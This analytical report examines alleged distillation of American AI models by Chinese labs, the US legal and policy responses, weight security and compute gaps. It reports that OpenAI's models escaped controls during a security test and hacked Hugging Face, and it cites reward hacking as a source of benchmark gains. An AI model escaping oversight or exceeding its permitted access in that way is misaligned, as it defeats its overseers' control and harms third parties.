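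Later versions could account for the list, but only if "V3" includes V3.2, because V3.1 appeared just two weeks after GPT-5, which left little time to collect GPT-5's answers and train on them. The stated period conflicts with the list whichever versions "V3" covers, because DeepSeek cannot have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it on 29 September. Either the distillation continued into the autumn or the list is wrong. A careless end date is the more charitable explanation, and it would not affect the rest of the claim.

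The list also does little to explain the original R1. The listed models available before R1 were all ordinary chat models, with no long reasoning for R1 to copy. OpenAI's o1 did reason at length, and Lambert recalls OpenAI accusing DeepSeek of extracting the model's hidden reasoning, but the agencies do not list o1.

Kimi K3 is a harder case. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. The agencies repeated the claim in September and called the amount of data "significant". Researchers quickly objected that the government had offered no evidence, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi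 K3*.

Collecting the data need not have taken long. Lambert estimates that recent supervised training sets contain around a million prompts. At the 640,000 exchanges a day that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, a lab could gather that many answers in two days. Using them takes longer, because the supervised stage comes near the start of post-training and months of filtering and reinforcement learning can follow. Lambert therefore thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3, though it could help later models. NDTV quotes an anonymous commentator who claims that Moonshot was already testing K3 in April or May. This is only a rumour, but if it is true, Fable 5 could not have shaped K3's early post-training.

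The agencies' account could still be correct. Moonshot could have used Fable late, to grade K3's answers or supply a final round of examples, much as MiniMax allegedly began using a new Claude model within a day of its release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, says in *On Kimi K3* that K3's distillation from Claude probably came largely from Fable. But given the dates, Moonshot had much more time to use older models. The version name that Greenblatt extracted belongs to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and is not on the agencies' list for Moonshot.

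Alibaba passes the test more easily. The distillation campaign alleged by Anthropic ended on 5 June 2026, and Qwen 3.8 Max came out on 2 August, which left eight weeks to train on the last answers and more than three months to train on the first. The answers could therefore have contributed to the model, but the dates don't show that they did.

### The core of the strategy, or a shortcut?

The agencies' best argument is the effort that the labs allegedly made. Companies short of time and engineers would not keep replacing thousands of blocked accounts and building systems to check answers for sabotage if the data hardly helped. K3's strengths and weaknesses are also consistent with distillation. It is strongest at coding and office tasks, which American models readily perform, and weaker at cyberattacks, which Fable usually refuses to help with. One user quoted by Mowshowitz suggests that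 Moonshot therefore had no cyber answers to copy. But Moonshot may simply have included little cyber material in its training data, and K3 is also weak at hard mathematics, which American models do not refuse to do.

Comparing K3's two training stages gives a rough upper limit on how much distillation helped. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt estimates that K3's pretraining is about eight months behind the American frontier. Mowshowitz's own median guess for the finished model is six months behind, and on the ECI it was four to five months behind at release. If these estimates are comparable, post-training reduced the lag by two to four months. Distillation can account for only part of that reduction, because Moonshot also ran its own reinforcement learning. However, the estimates are uncertain, and distilled text may have entered pretraining too.

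AI researcher Gavin Leech, quoted by Mowshowitz, gives the only detailed breakdown in the debate. He guesses that distillation from Claude explains 15% of K3's "outsized benchmark gains": 3 points from imitating Claude's answers, 5 from using Claude to grade Moonshot's synthetic data, and 7 from using it to reject bad answers. He attributes 25% to tuning for benchmarks, 20% to cheating and reward hacking, and 10% to innovations that American labs did not already have. These guesses cover only K3's outsized gains, so the 15% is not a share of its total capability.

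Several well-placed people consider distillation a useful supplement. Lambert writes that he would not call it a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training, and that it is becoming less important as they scale up reinforcement learning. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had recently joined OpenAI, wrote that K3's performance could not be "explained away by distillation". OpenAI competes with Moonshot and accuses Chinese labs of distillation, so Ball had little incentive to say this. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking site Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. However, Arena's rankings are based on users' preferences, and users can like a distilled model as much as any other.

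These researchers and the agencies may be answering different questions. Distillation can be central to how a lab works today and still add little to its models' capability, if a nearly equal substitute exists. The Zyphra essay describes one substitute, which is paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. American companies already do this through firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same work. The author suspects that Chinese labs query models instead, as Zyphra does, because it is much cheaper. Strong open-weight models are another substitute, although some may have skills that their makers distilled from Claude.

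Labs also distil from their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that most frontier labs now use distillation to merge their own specialised models into one. A Chinese lab whose technical report mentions distillation often may therefore be distilling from its own models.

The evidence suggests that distillation saved Chinese labs months, probably only a few. The evidence is weakest for the original R1 and strongest for coding and agent skills since late 2025, where the alleged campaigns were largest and the labs had the most to learn from Claude. The agencies' word "core" would be justified if the labs had no other way to start their models' reinforcement learning, but R1-Zero is good evidence that they did.

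### What could settle the argument?

SCSP takes the alleged distillation campaigns very seriously but cautions that benchmark data "cannot separate indigenous progress from gains due to distillation". Mowshowitz notes that a preliminary ECI score put K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so any distillation from Fable gave it no visible extra boost. But if Chinese labs had been distilling all along, the trend would already include the effect.

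An ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and measures how much performance drops, would directly test how much distillation contributes. A lab would start with two copies of the same base model, train one on answers from American models and the other on the best available substitute, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. The last stage matters because it might erase an early advantage. Moonshot or Alibaba could run the test on its own data. Outsiders could approximate it with V3-Base, whose weights DeepSeek published. By DeepSeek's figures, R1's post-training cost about $294,000 in chip time, which a university or government institute could afford.

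A second test would be how the lag changes after American companies cut off access. Suppose the lag is five months at the cutoff. If answers from American models save Chinese labs two months in each generation, the lag should rise to about seven months and then level off. If the labs cannot advance without those answers, it should grow by a month every month and reach 17 months after a year. Stored answers and access to other companies' models would delay any effect.

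*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a post on the technology blog Interconnected, predicts a temporary setback for labs that rely on distillation, with independent labs suffering most. Big companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's videos and Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices. The delay to GLM-5.5, which Reuters links partly to better blocking, fits that prediction. But Washington tightened its rules on remote access to chips in November 2026, just as the blocking began to work, so either could explain a slowdown across all Chinese labs. Comparing labs that face the same chip rules but distilled American models to different degrees would help separate the two effects. If distillation matters as much as the agencies claim, MiniMax should fall further behind than DeepSeek, and both should lose more ground in coding than in fields where they had little to copy.

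## Which of these practices is theft, and what is known to have been stolen?

A lab that used disguised accounts to collect Claude's answers and trained on them broke Anthropic's rules, but it did not necessarily steal anything. American officials often call both this practice, known as distillation, and copying files from a company's servers "theft". The law treats the two very differently. In November 2026 a Reuters report in The Straits Times said that distillation "is not illegal". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions only for campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some do not. Four areas of American law could determine which campaigns count as theft.

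### Contract, copyright, secrets and computer misuse

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. A customer who accepts terms that forbid using a model's answers to train a competitor, and then does so, has breached the contract whether or not the answers are anyone's property. Most of the obstacles are practical. A reseller may have opened the account, in which case the lab itself never accepted the terms. The American company would also have to prove what the lab did with the answers, then collect damages in China. Copyright law could also block the claim. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed contract claims over scraped social media posts, reasoning that X could not use its terms to control the copying of material it did not own. A distiller could make the same argument about a model's answers.

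Copyright is the weakest of the four theories, mainly because it is unclear who owns a model's output. OpenAI's terms assign its rights in an answer to the customer who asked for it. But American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so there may be no rights to assign. A distiller could also claim fair use and cite a June 2025 ruling in a case against Anthropic. A federal judge in San Francisco held that training Claude on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not.

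A trade-secret claim is more promising but largely untested. US law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The taker must also have used "improper means", which include misrepresentation, and that fits the use of false accounts. But the statute expressly allows reverse engineering, and a distiller can say that it only studied a product on open sale. The American companies could cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) in reply. In that case, a federal appeals court accepted that using a bot to collect a vast number of insurance quotes might misappropriate the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

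The labs' best candidate for a trade secret is the raw reasoning they hide from customers. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that OpenAI says it disrupted an effort to extract such reasoning and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot. Ordinary answers are a harder case, and Just Security, which favours sanctions, calls it a "novel question" whether systematically extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets.

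The same article suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, may fit better because the labs allegedly used fraudulent credentials to get past access restrictions. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people who are allowed into a system do not violate the law just by using what they find there for a forbidden purpose. This ruling would protect a paying customer whose only offence was to train a model on the answers, but it would give less protection to a lab that Anthropic had banned and that came back under another name. Prosecutors would still struggle to bring anyone in China to trial.

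Calls for new laws against distillation suggest that prosecutors cannot confidently bring such cases under existing law. In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged Congress to create "new statutory tools to criminalize" intentional distillation that violates terms of service.

The charge of hypocrisy against the American labs also has a legal basis, because their scraping of websites may have violated those sites' terms. Just Security replies that the Chinese labs allegedly relied on fraudulent accounts, and that authors who think an American lab infringed their copyright can sue it in an American court. The second reply is stronger, but it supports government action where private lawsuits cannot reach and doesn't justify classifying distillation as theft. The article accepts this and bases its case for sanctions on national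 security, not on the "commercial innocence" of American companies.

### What Washington has done about distillation

The White House took its first formal step on 23 April 2026, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, put his accusations in a memo. According to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026), the administration would work with American AI companies to identify distillation campaigns. Kratsios committed it to sharing information with the companies, helping them coordinate, developing best practices and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. He also warned that distillers could remove a model's safety protections, according to ASIS International, and that their products could appear comparable to American ones "on select benchmarks", which is a narrower claim than saying that distillation produces an equal model.

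The State Department then sent Beijing a formal complaint. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) called the planned measures reasonable but "underwhelming" in substance, and compared them to the ones that had failed to stop 20 years of Chinese intellectual-property theft. He thought the labs valued the technology too much to be deterred. The memo did not mention chip controls, which he considers Washington's best tool, and he suspected they were left out because of a forthcoming meeting between Trump and Xi.

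Even the plan to help companies coordinate faces uncertainty about antitrust law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about distillation, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that they shared little because they were unsure what the law lets competitors tell each other. In 2014, the US government resolved a similar worry about cybersecurity by stating publicly that antitrust law was no barrier to legitimate sharing. The article proposes a similar statement for distillation.

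Congress was working on a tougher response. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to none a week later, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill avoids the question of whether answers are property by defining a new kind of wrong, the "model extraction attack". In the text as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), this means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model, while doing any one of the following:

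- getting round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- using fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- violating terms that specifically prohibit training another model on the outputs.

Under the bill, a foreign company that used its real name and paid for access could still commit an "attack" just by breaking a no-training clause. Officials could infer the purpose of its queries from their volume, their focus on particular skills, the coordinated use of several accounts, and their timing relative to another model's development. Anthropic relied on much the same signs when it accused MiniMax. The bill would therefore let officials act without seeing the Chinese lab's training data, which is the evidence that American companies lack.

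The protection covers only closed models owned by Americans, so nothing an American company did to a Chinese one would count as an extraction attack. The opening section also includes model weights among the things attackers can acquire this way, which goes well beyond ordinary distillation. Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that queries can reveal some weights. For under $20, they recovered one matrix from the final layer of two small OpenAI models, but not the rest of either model.

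If the bill became law, officials would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the resellers who supply accounts. The Commerce Department and other agencies would then vote on whether to put the attackers on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. The president could also freeze their property, but would not have to. Just Security sees this discretion as a strength because it gives Washington bargaining power. The assessment could also help settle the dispute over how much each lab relies on distillation, which officials would have to examine. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates the cost at about $35 million through 2031, which is small for a programme meant to monitor a whole industry.

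The bill had not passed either chamber by late April, and Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Hansen defines distillation as a process that uses false accounts, which makes the technique itself sound fraudulent. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the House committee on China wanted to go further. It called for the Commerce Department to treat model extraction as industrial espionage and for cases to go to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

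On 23 July 2026, days after the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5, Bessent threatened a response, saying sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table". Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, noted at the time that ownership of the data in AI systems remained a fraught question. Apparently neither sanctions nor an Entity List designation had followed by mid-November, when Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation and it pointed to earlier statements, including Bessent's.

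The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI gave American companies technical advice and named six Chinese developers. In their summary, the agencies accuse the developers of violating terms of use, though some news outlets described the advisory as an accusation of trade-secret theft, as in WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. In October two members of the House proposed another bill. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define a distillation attack and set voluntary standards for preventing one.

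The binding restrictions of November 2026 concerned chips. That month, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List over the suspected diversion of AI chips to China, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports. A listing for distillation might not achieve much on its own. Z.ai, which the department listed for helping to modernise China's military, has kept releasing strong models. Other listed Chinese companies have set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks, according to Just Security.

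American companies' own defences may have had more effect so far, as the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 suggests. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the Reuters report in The Business Times, says these defences have also slowed Moonshot. It adds that Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by September, far more than in its earlier accusations.

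### China's position

Beijing treats the issue as a pretext for holding Chinese companies back. Its embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander". In September the commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking to monopolize the AI industry and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as an excuse to suppress Chinese companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The threat is serious because China could restrict exports of critical minerals, as it has done before, and the United States has little capacity to process some of them.

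A longer commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai makes a similar argument, describing the April memo as part of a new round of technology controls and attributing it to American unease about China's progress, particularly with open models. The unease is real, but it isn't evidence for or against the accusations. Chinese officials have said in private that they are open to acting against intellectual-property theft, so the dispute is mainly over whether distillation counts as theft.

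### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the clearest proven theft of American AI technology for China's benefit. It did not involve distillation. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on its supercomputing data centres. According to the Justice Department, he began uploading confidential files to his personal cloud account in May 2022. He copied material from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. This helped him avoid detection.

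Within weeks of the first uploads, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. By 2023 he was running his own company in China, and he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure.

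Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. They later sorted the files into seven categories and charged him twice for each, once with theft of trade secrets and once with economic espionage. Economic espionage is harder to prove because prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an entity it controls. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents could not be secret because thousands of Google employees had access to them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts. The maximum sentence is ten years for each theft count and 15 years for each espionage count.

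The jury found that Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages. They described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on Nvidia-type graphics processors, a specialised network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They could save a company years of trial and error in building a data centre. They do not contain the weights of Gemini or any other model, and a lab could not learn how to train one from these files alone. A Chinese lab would also need chips to use the designs. The case proves that an insider with ties to China could take valuable secrets from a leading AI company for about a year, but it does not link those secrets to DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or any other model that has narrowed the gap.

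### Secrets and weights

Less is publicly known about the theft of algorithmic secrets. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from an employees' discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI believed that he was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, and did not tell the FBI. In August 2025 Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI, which is also an American company.

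| What was taken | Public case | Known link to the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|
| Files on chips and infrastructure | Ding's theft from Google, 2022–2023 | The jury convicted him of economic espionage |
| Details of AI methods | Hack of OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | None |
| Weights | Leak of Meta's first Llama model, 2023 | None |

Meta shared the Llama weights with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them online, so the leak did not involve a break-in. Llama was not a frontier model, and Meta itself published the weights of its successor.

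No public court case, official finding or company disclosure has established that China has stolen a frontier model's weights, so the theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* has no known precedent. US intelligence agencies do think that China has the motive. According to Just Security, their 2025 threat assessment concluded that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. In September 2026 Google's threat researchers reported that hackers with a range of motives were increasingly going after AI companies' models and source code, but this does not show that any of them succeeded in stealing a model.

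The less likely a theft is to become public, the weaker the lack of a public case is as evidence against one. Suppose we start with a 30% estimate that China has stolen the weights of a frontier model. If half of all such thefts would have become public by now, the lack of a public case should lower that estimate to about 18%. If only one in ten would have, it should lower it only to 28%. The second assumption may be closer to the truth. Google took more than a year and a half to discover Ding's first uploads, even though he was an employee using his own account. A company that discovers a theft may keep quiet to protect its reputation, and intelligence agencies may keep quiet to protect their sources.

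The distillation campaigns are modest evidence against a theft of model weights that benefited the labs. A lab with a current version of Claude's weights could generate as many answers as its chips allowed, so it would have little reason to pay resellers and keep replacing blocked fake accounts. This doesn't rule out a theft by a Chinese intelligence agency that kept the weights to itself, or a theft of an older model that the labs no longer found useful.

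### RAND's five security levels

Whether such a theft is feasible depends on the labs' defences. The standard scale for rating them comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each would probably stop.

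| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 and a few days |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten experts, up to $1 million and several months |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, up to $10 million and a year |
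| SL5 | A leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and several years |

*AI 2027* starts OpenBrain at security level 2 (SL2). A lab would need SL5 to stop China from stealing a model that Chinese leaders badly wanted. The RAND researchers thought SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Real labs seldom rate themselves on this scale. Anthropic came close in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protection for its most capable models. It said the new standard should stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target the company specifically. That is roughly SL3, minus protection against sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4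 for models that could automate it. These are goals tied to future capabilities and don't describe Google's present security. Neither company claims in these statements that it could keep out a determined Chinese agency.

Further doubts arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped the controls on an internal security test and hacked Hugging Face, as Hansen recounts. OpenAI says the models also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. They had an easier task than a foreign hacker because they started inside OpenAI's network, but a spy employed there would also start inside it.

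The size of a model's weights helps protect them from theft. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. If the lab limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the same theft takes about three months and is much easier to notice. Anthropic included such limits in its 2025 measures. They would not have stopped Ding, whose 2,000 pages could have passed through in minutes, and they don't prevent a researcher from taking remembered knowledge of a method to another job.

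## Is computing power, more than talent or secrets, what holds Chinese labs back?

A lab needs chips both to run a stolen model and to test its own ideas. Chinese labs have far fewer than their American rivals. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's new AI compute has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The AI Futures Project relied on a similar imbalance when it predicted that America would win the race. But Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier despite the shortage, so it is unclear how much of the lag the shortage explains.

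### A tenth of the world's compute

The American share of new compute is growing. It was 60 to 63% each year from 2022 to 2024 and about 72% in 2025, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that it reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is larger when measured by number of chips, at about 18% of the total, but many of its chips are less powerful.

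Epoch bases these shares on customs records, which show a chip's official destination, not its user. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia adds to Malaysia's total. Smuggled chips are another source of error. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same number of operations per second. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. China had obtained roughly 1.2 million more through legal purchases and domestic production, bringing its total to between 8 and 9% of the world's compute. Epoch's 90% range for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which puts China's total between 7 and 13%.

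The United States also spends far more than China. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $764 billion in capital spending for the United States in 2026 and $102 billion for China. Chinese labs also have less income to spend. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

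### Better scores with one eightieth of the compute

The contrast between individual models can be even greater. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI. xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, 83 times as many. Yet K2 Thinking scored six points higher on the ECI, and the two scores' uncertainty ranges do not overlap.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | ECI score |
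|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 145.3 |
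| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.1 |

Some of the difference comes from the nine months between the two models. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, or ten points in nine months, so a lab that kept pace with the field would have gained more than six points. But time is not the main explanation for the compute ratio, because DeepSeek released R1 a month before Grok 3, and R1 scored about the same with one eighty-eighth of the compute.

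Grok 3 is a poor comparison. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same month, and it scored three points higher with less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch suspects that both Grok models were inefficient for their size. The version of Grok 3 in the table probably also answered without long reasoning, since the smaller Grok 3 mini scored two points higher when set to reason at length. GPT-5 is a better comparison. It used about 16 times as much compute as Moonshot's model and scored five points higher three months earlier.

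Epoch's figure for K2 Thinking's training compute may leave out some of the reinforcement learning. Pretraining took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. That leaves 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of Epoch's total for everything after pretraining. If Moonshot used three times Epoch's total, GPT-5 would have used about five times as much compute as K2 Thinking, rather than 16 times. Neither figure includes the experiments that preceded the final run.

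Distilled data could also make Moonshot look more efficient than it is, because the compute that went into the teacher model doesn't count towards the student's total. The NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse Moonshot of distilling American models since mid-2025, when K2 Thinking was probably in development. Epoch guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs several times over, but calls the guess weak. One piece of evidence is the open model Olmo 3, which beat comparable models with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's recipe, so Epoch treats a sixfold reduction as the upper limit on what distillation contributed in that case.

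Better methods probably explain some of what remains. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used slightly more compute than Moonshot's K2 Thinking and scored more than five points lower. OpenAI had full access to its own secrets when it built the model, so lacking American secrets does not seem to have put Moonshot at a disadvantage at this scale. But this is only one pair of models, and K2 Thinking came out three months later. OpenAI also designed gpt-oss-120b to be cheap to run and had little reason to put its best unpublished methods into a model it was giving away.

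### How long a lag should the shortage cause?

A rough calculation shows whether compute alone could account for the lag. Suppose a leading lab's training compute grows fourfold each year, and better methods triple what it gets from each operation. Researchers have estimated rates of about this size for recent years. The lab's effective compute, which combines the two, then grows twelvefold a year. A rival with equally good methods but a tenth of the compute would reach the leader's present level after:

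log 10 / log 12 ≈ 0.93 years

That is about 11 months, whereas most broad measures in 2026 put the lag at four to eight months. Compute could therefore explain the whole lag even if Chinese labs had methods and researchers as good as the Americans'. Chinese labs seem to do better than their chips alone would allow, through some mixture of distillation and their own efficiency. The result depends on the assumed growth rates. If the frontier's effective compute grew thirtyfold a year, a tenfold shortage would put Chinese labs only eight months behind, leaving less of a gap for distillation and efficiency to make up.

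### Fewer chips mean fewer experiments

The calculation assumes equal methods, but a chip shortage also makes better methods harder to find. AI companies, including MiniMax and Zhipu, use most of their compute for experiments rather than final training runs. If a convincing test of a new architecture takes 1,000 H100s for a week, a lab that reserves 2,000 chips for such tests can run about 100 a year, while a lab that reserves 20,000 can run about 1,000. The larger lab can test more ideas that are unlikely to work, and it gets its answers sooner, though it won't find ten times as many improvements, because researchers try the most promising ideas first.

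Small tests are a poor substitute for large ones because some problems appear only in large models, as Moonshot's exploding attention scores did. Some innovations, such as the transformer, also bring larger gains in larger training runs, which helps the labs that already have the most compute.

A lab with little compute can let others run the experiments and copy what works. Epoch thinks this happens often but doubts it could close a tenfold gap in compute. Even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would move further ahead in that time. Labs with more compute can copy too, especially from Chinese labs that publish their methods. If both sides gain equally, the gap stays tenfold. Distillation is the exception, because it helps followers far more than leaders.

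Chinese lab leaders describe much the same constraint. In a 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. He blamed weaker model designs and training for half of the gap and less efficient use of data for the other half. By his account, methods were also a handicap, at least before V3 and R1. DeepSeek's late-2025 report on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute.

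At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said American companies had perhaps 10 to 100 times as much compute. He said OpenAI could devote much of its compute to research on the next generation, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. Epoch reports that Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, said the gap with the United States may be "actually widening".

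These executives have reasons to stress chips, since a shortage is a more flattering explanation than weak research and may help win state support. Anthropic, an American competitor, also argues that compute limits Chinese labs. It says distillation and loopholes in the chip rules have kept them close, and that closing both routes could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such measures, but Chan, who has no such stake, also told Congress that export controls and limited capital restrict the labs' access to compute.

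### Huawei's memory problem

China's main hope of making up the shortage at home is Huawei, whose Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Even at the optimistic end of Epoch's range, Huawei would produce only 6% as much compute as Nvidia.

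Export controls restrict the quality and number of Huawei's chips. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia. For now, the tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Chinese companies bought more than ten million foreign stacks before Washington restricted their sale in December 2024. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

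Huawei has adapted its products to the shortage. Half of its 2026 chips use slower memory, which works well when a model is reading a prompt but not when it is writing the answer. Only about 240,000 chips, or 16%, use high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could remain at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Futurum Group's consultancy report *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about China. It puts Chinese high-bandwidth memory only one product generation behind the leaders, because China's CXMT is now shipping a type that South Korea's SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024. Epoch puts the gap at two generations. This disagreement matters less than it seems, because Epoch's low forecast rests mainly on how much memory Chinese factories can make. A factory can catch up in design long before it catches up in volume.

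Software is a further obstacle. When DeepSeek tried to train a planned R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei does better at connecting large numbers of chips, and it plans systems of 8,192 chips this year. However, data traveling between distant chips must share parts of the network, and Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows the systems down.

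### Buying and smuggling American chips

China also gets Nvidia chips, some of them legally. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with export rules, and Chinese companies had bought about 1.5 million by April 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Together, those chips match the arithmetic speed of only 224,000 H100s. But the H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for running finished models. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore understates how much the H20 helps a lab serve customers or generate answers for reinforcement learning.

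Washington dropped the H20 restriction in July 2025, but Beijing then discouraged purchases. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau said it would consider exports of the much stronger H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal (BIS, 2026). The rule, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of each product to China at half the volume that American customers receive. But sales had stalled by spring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

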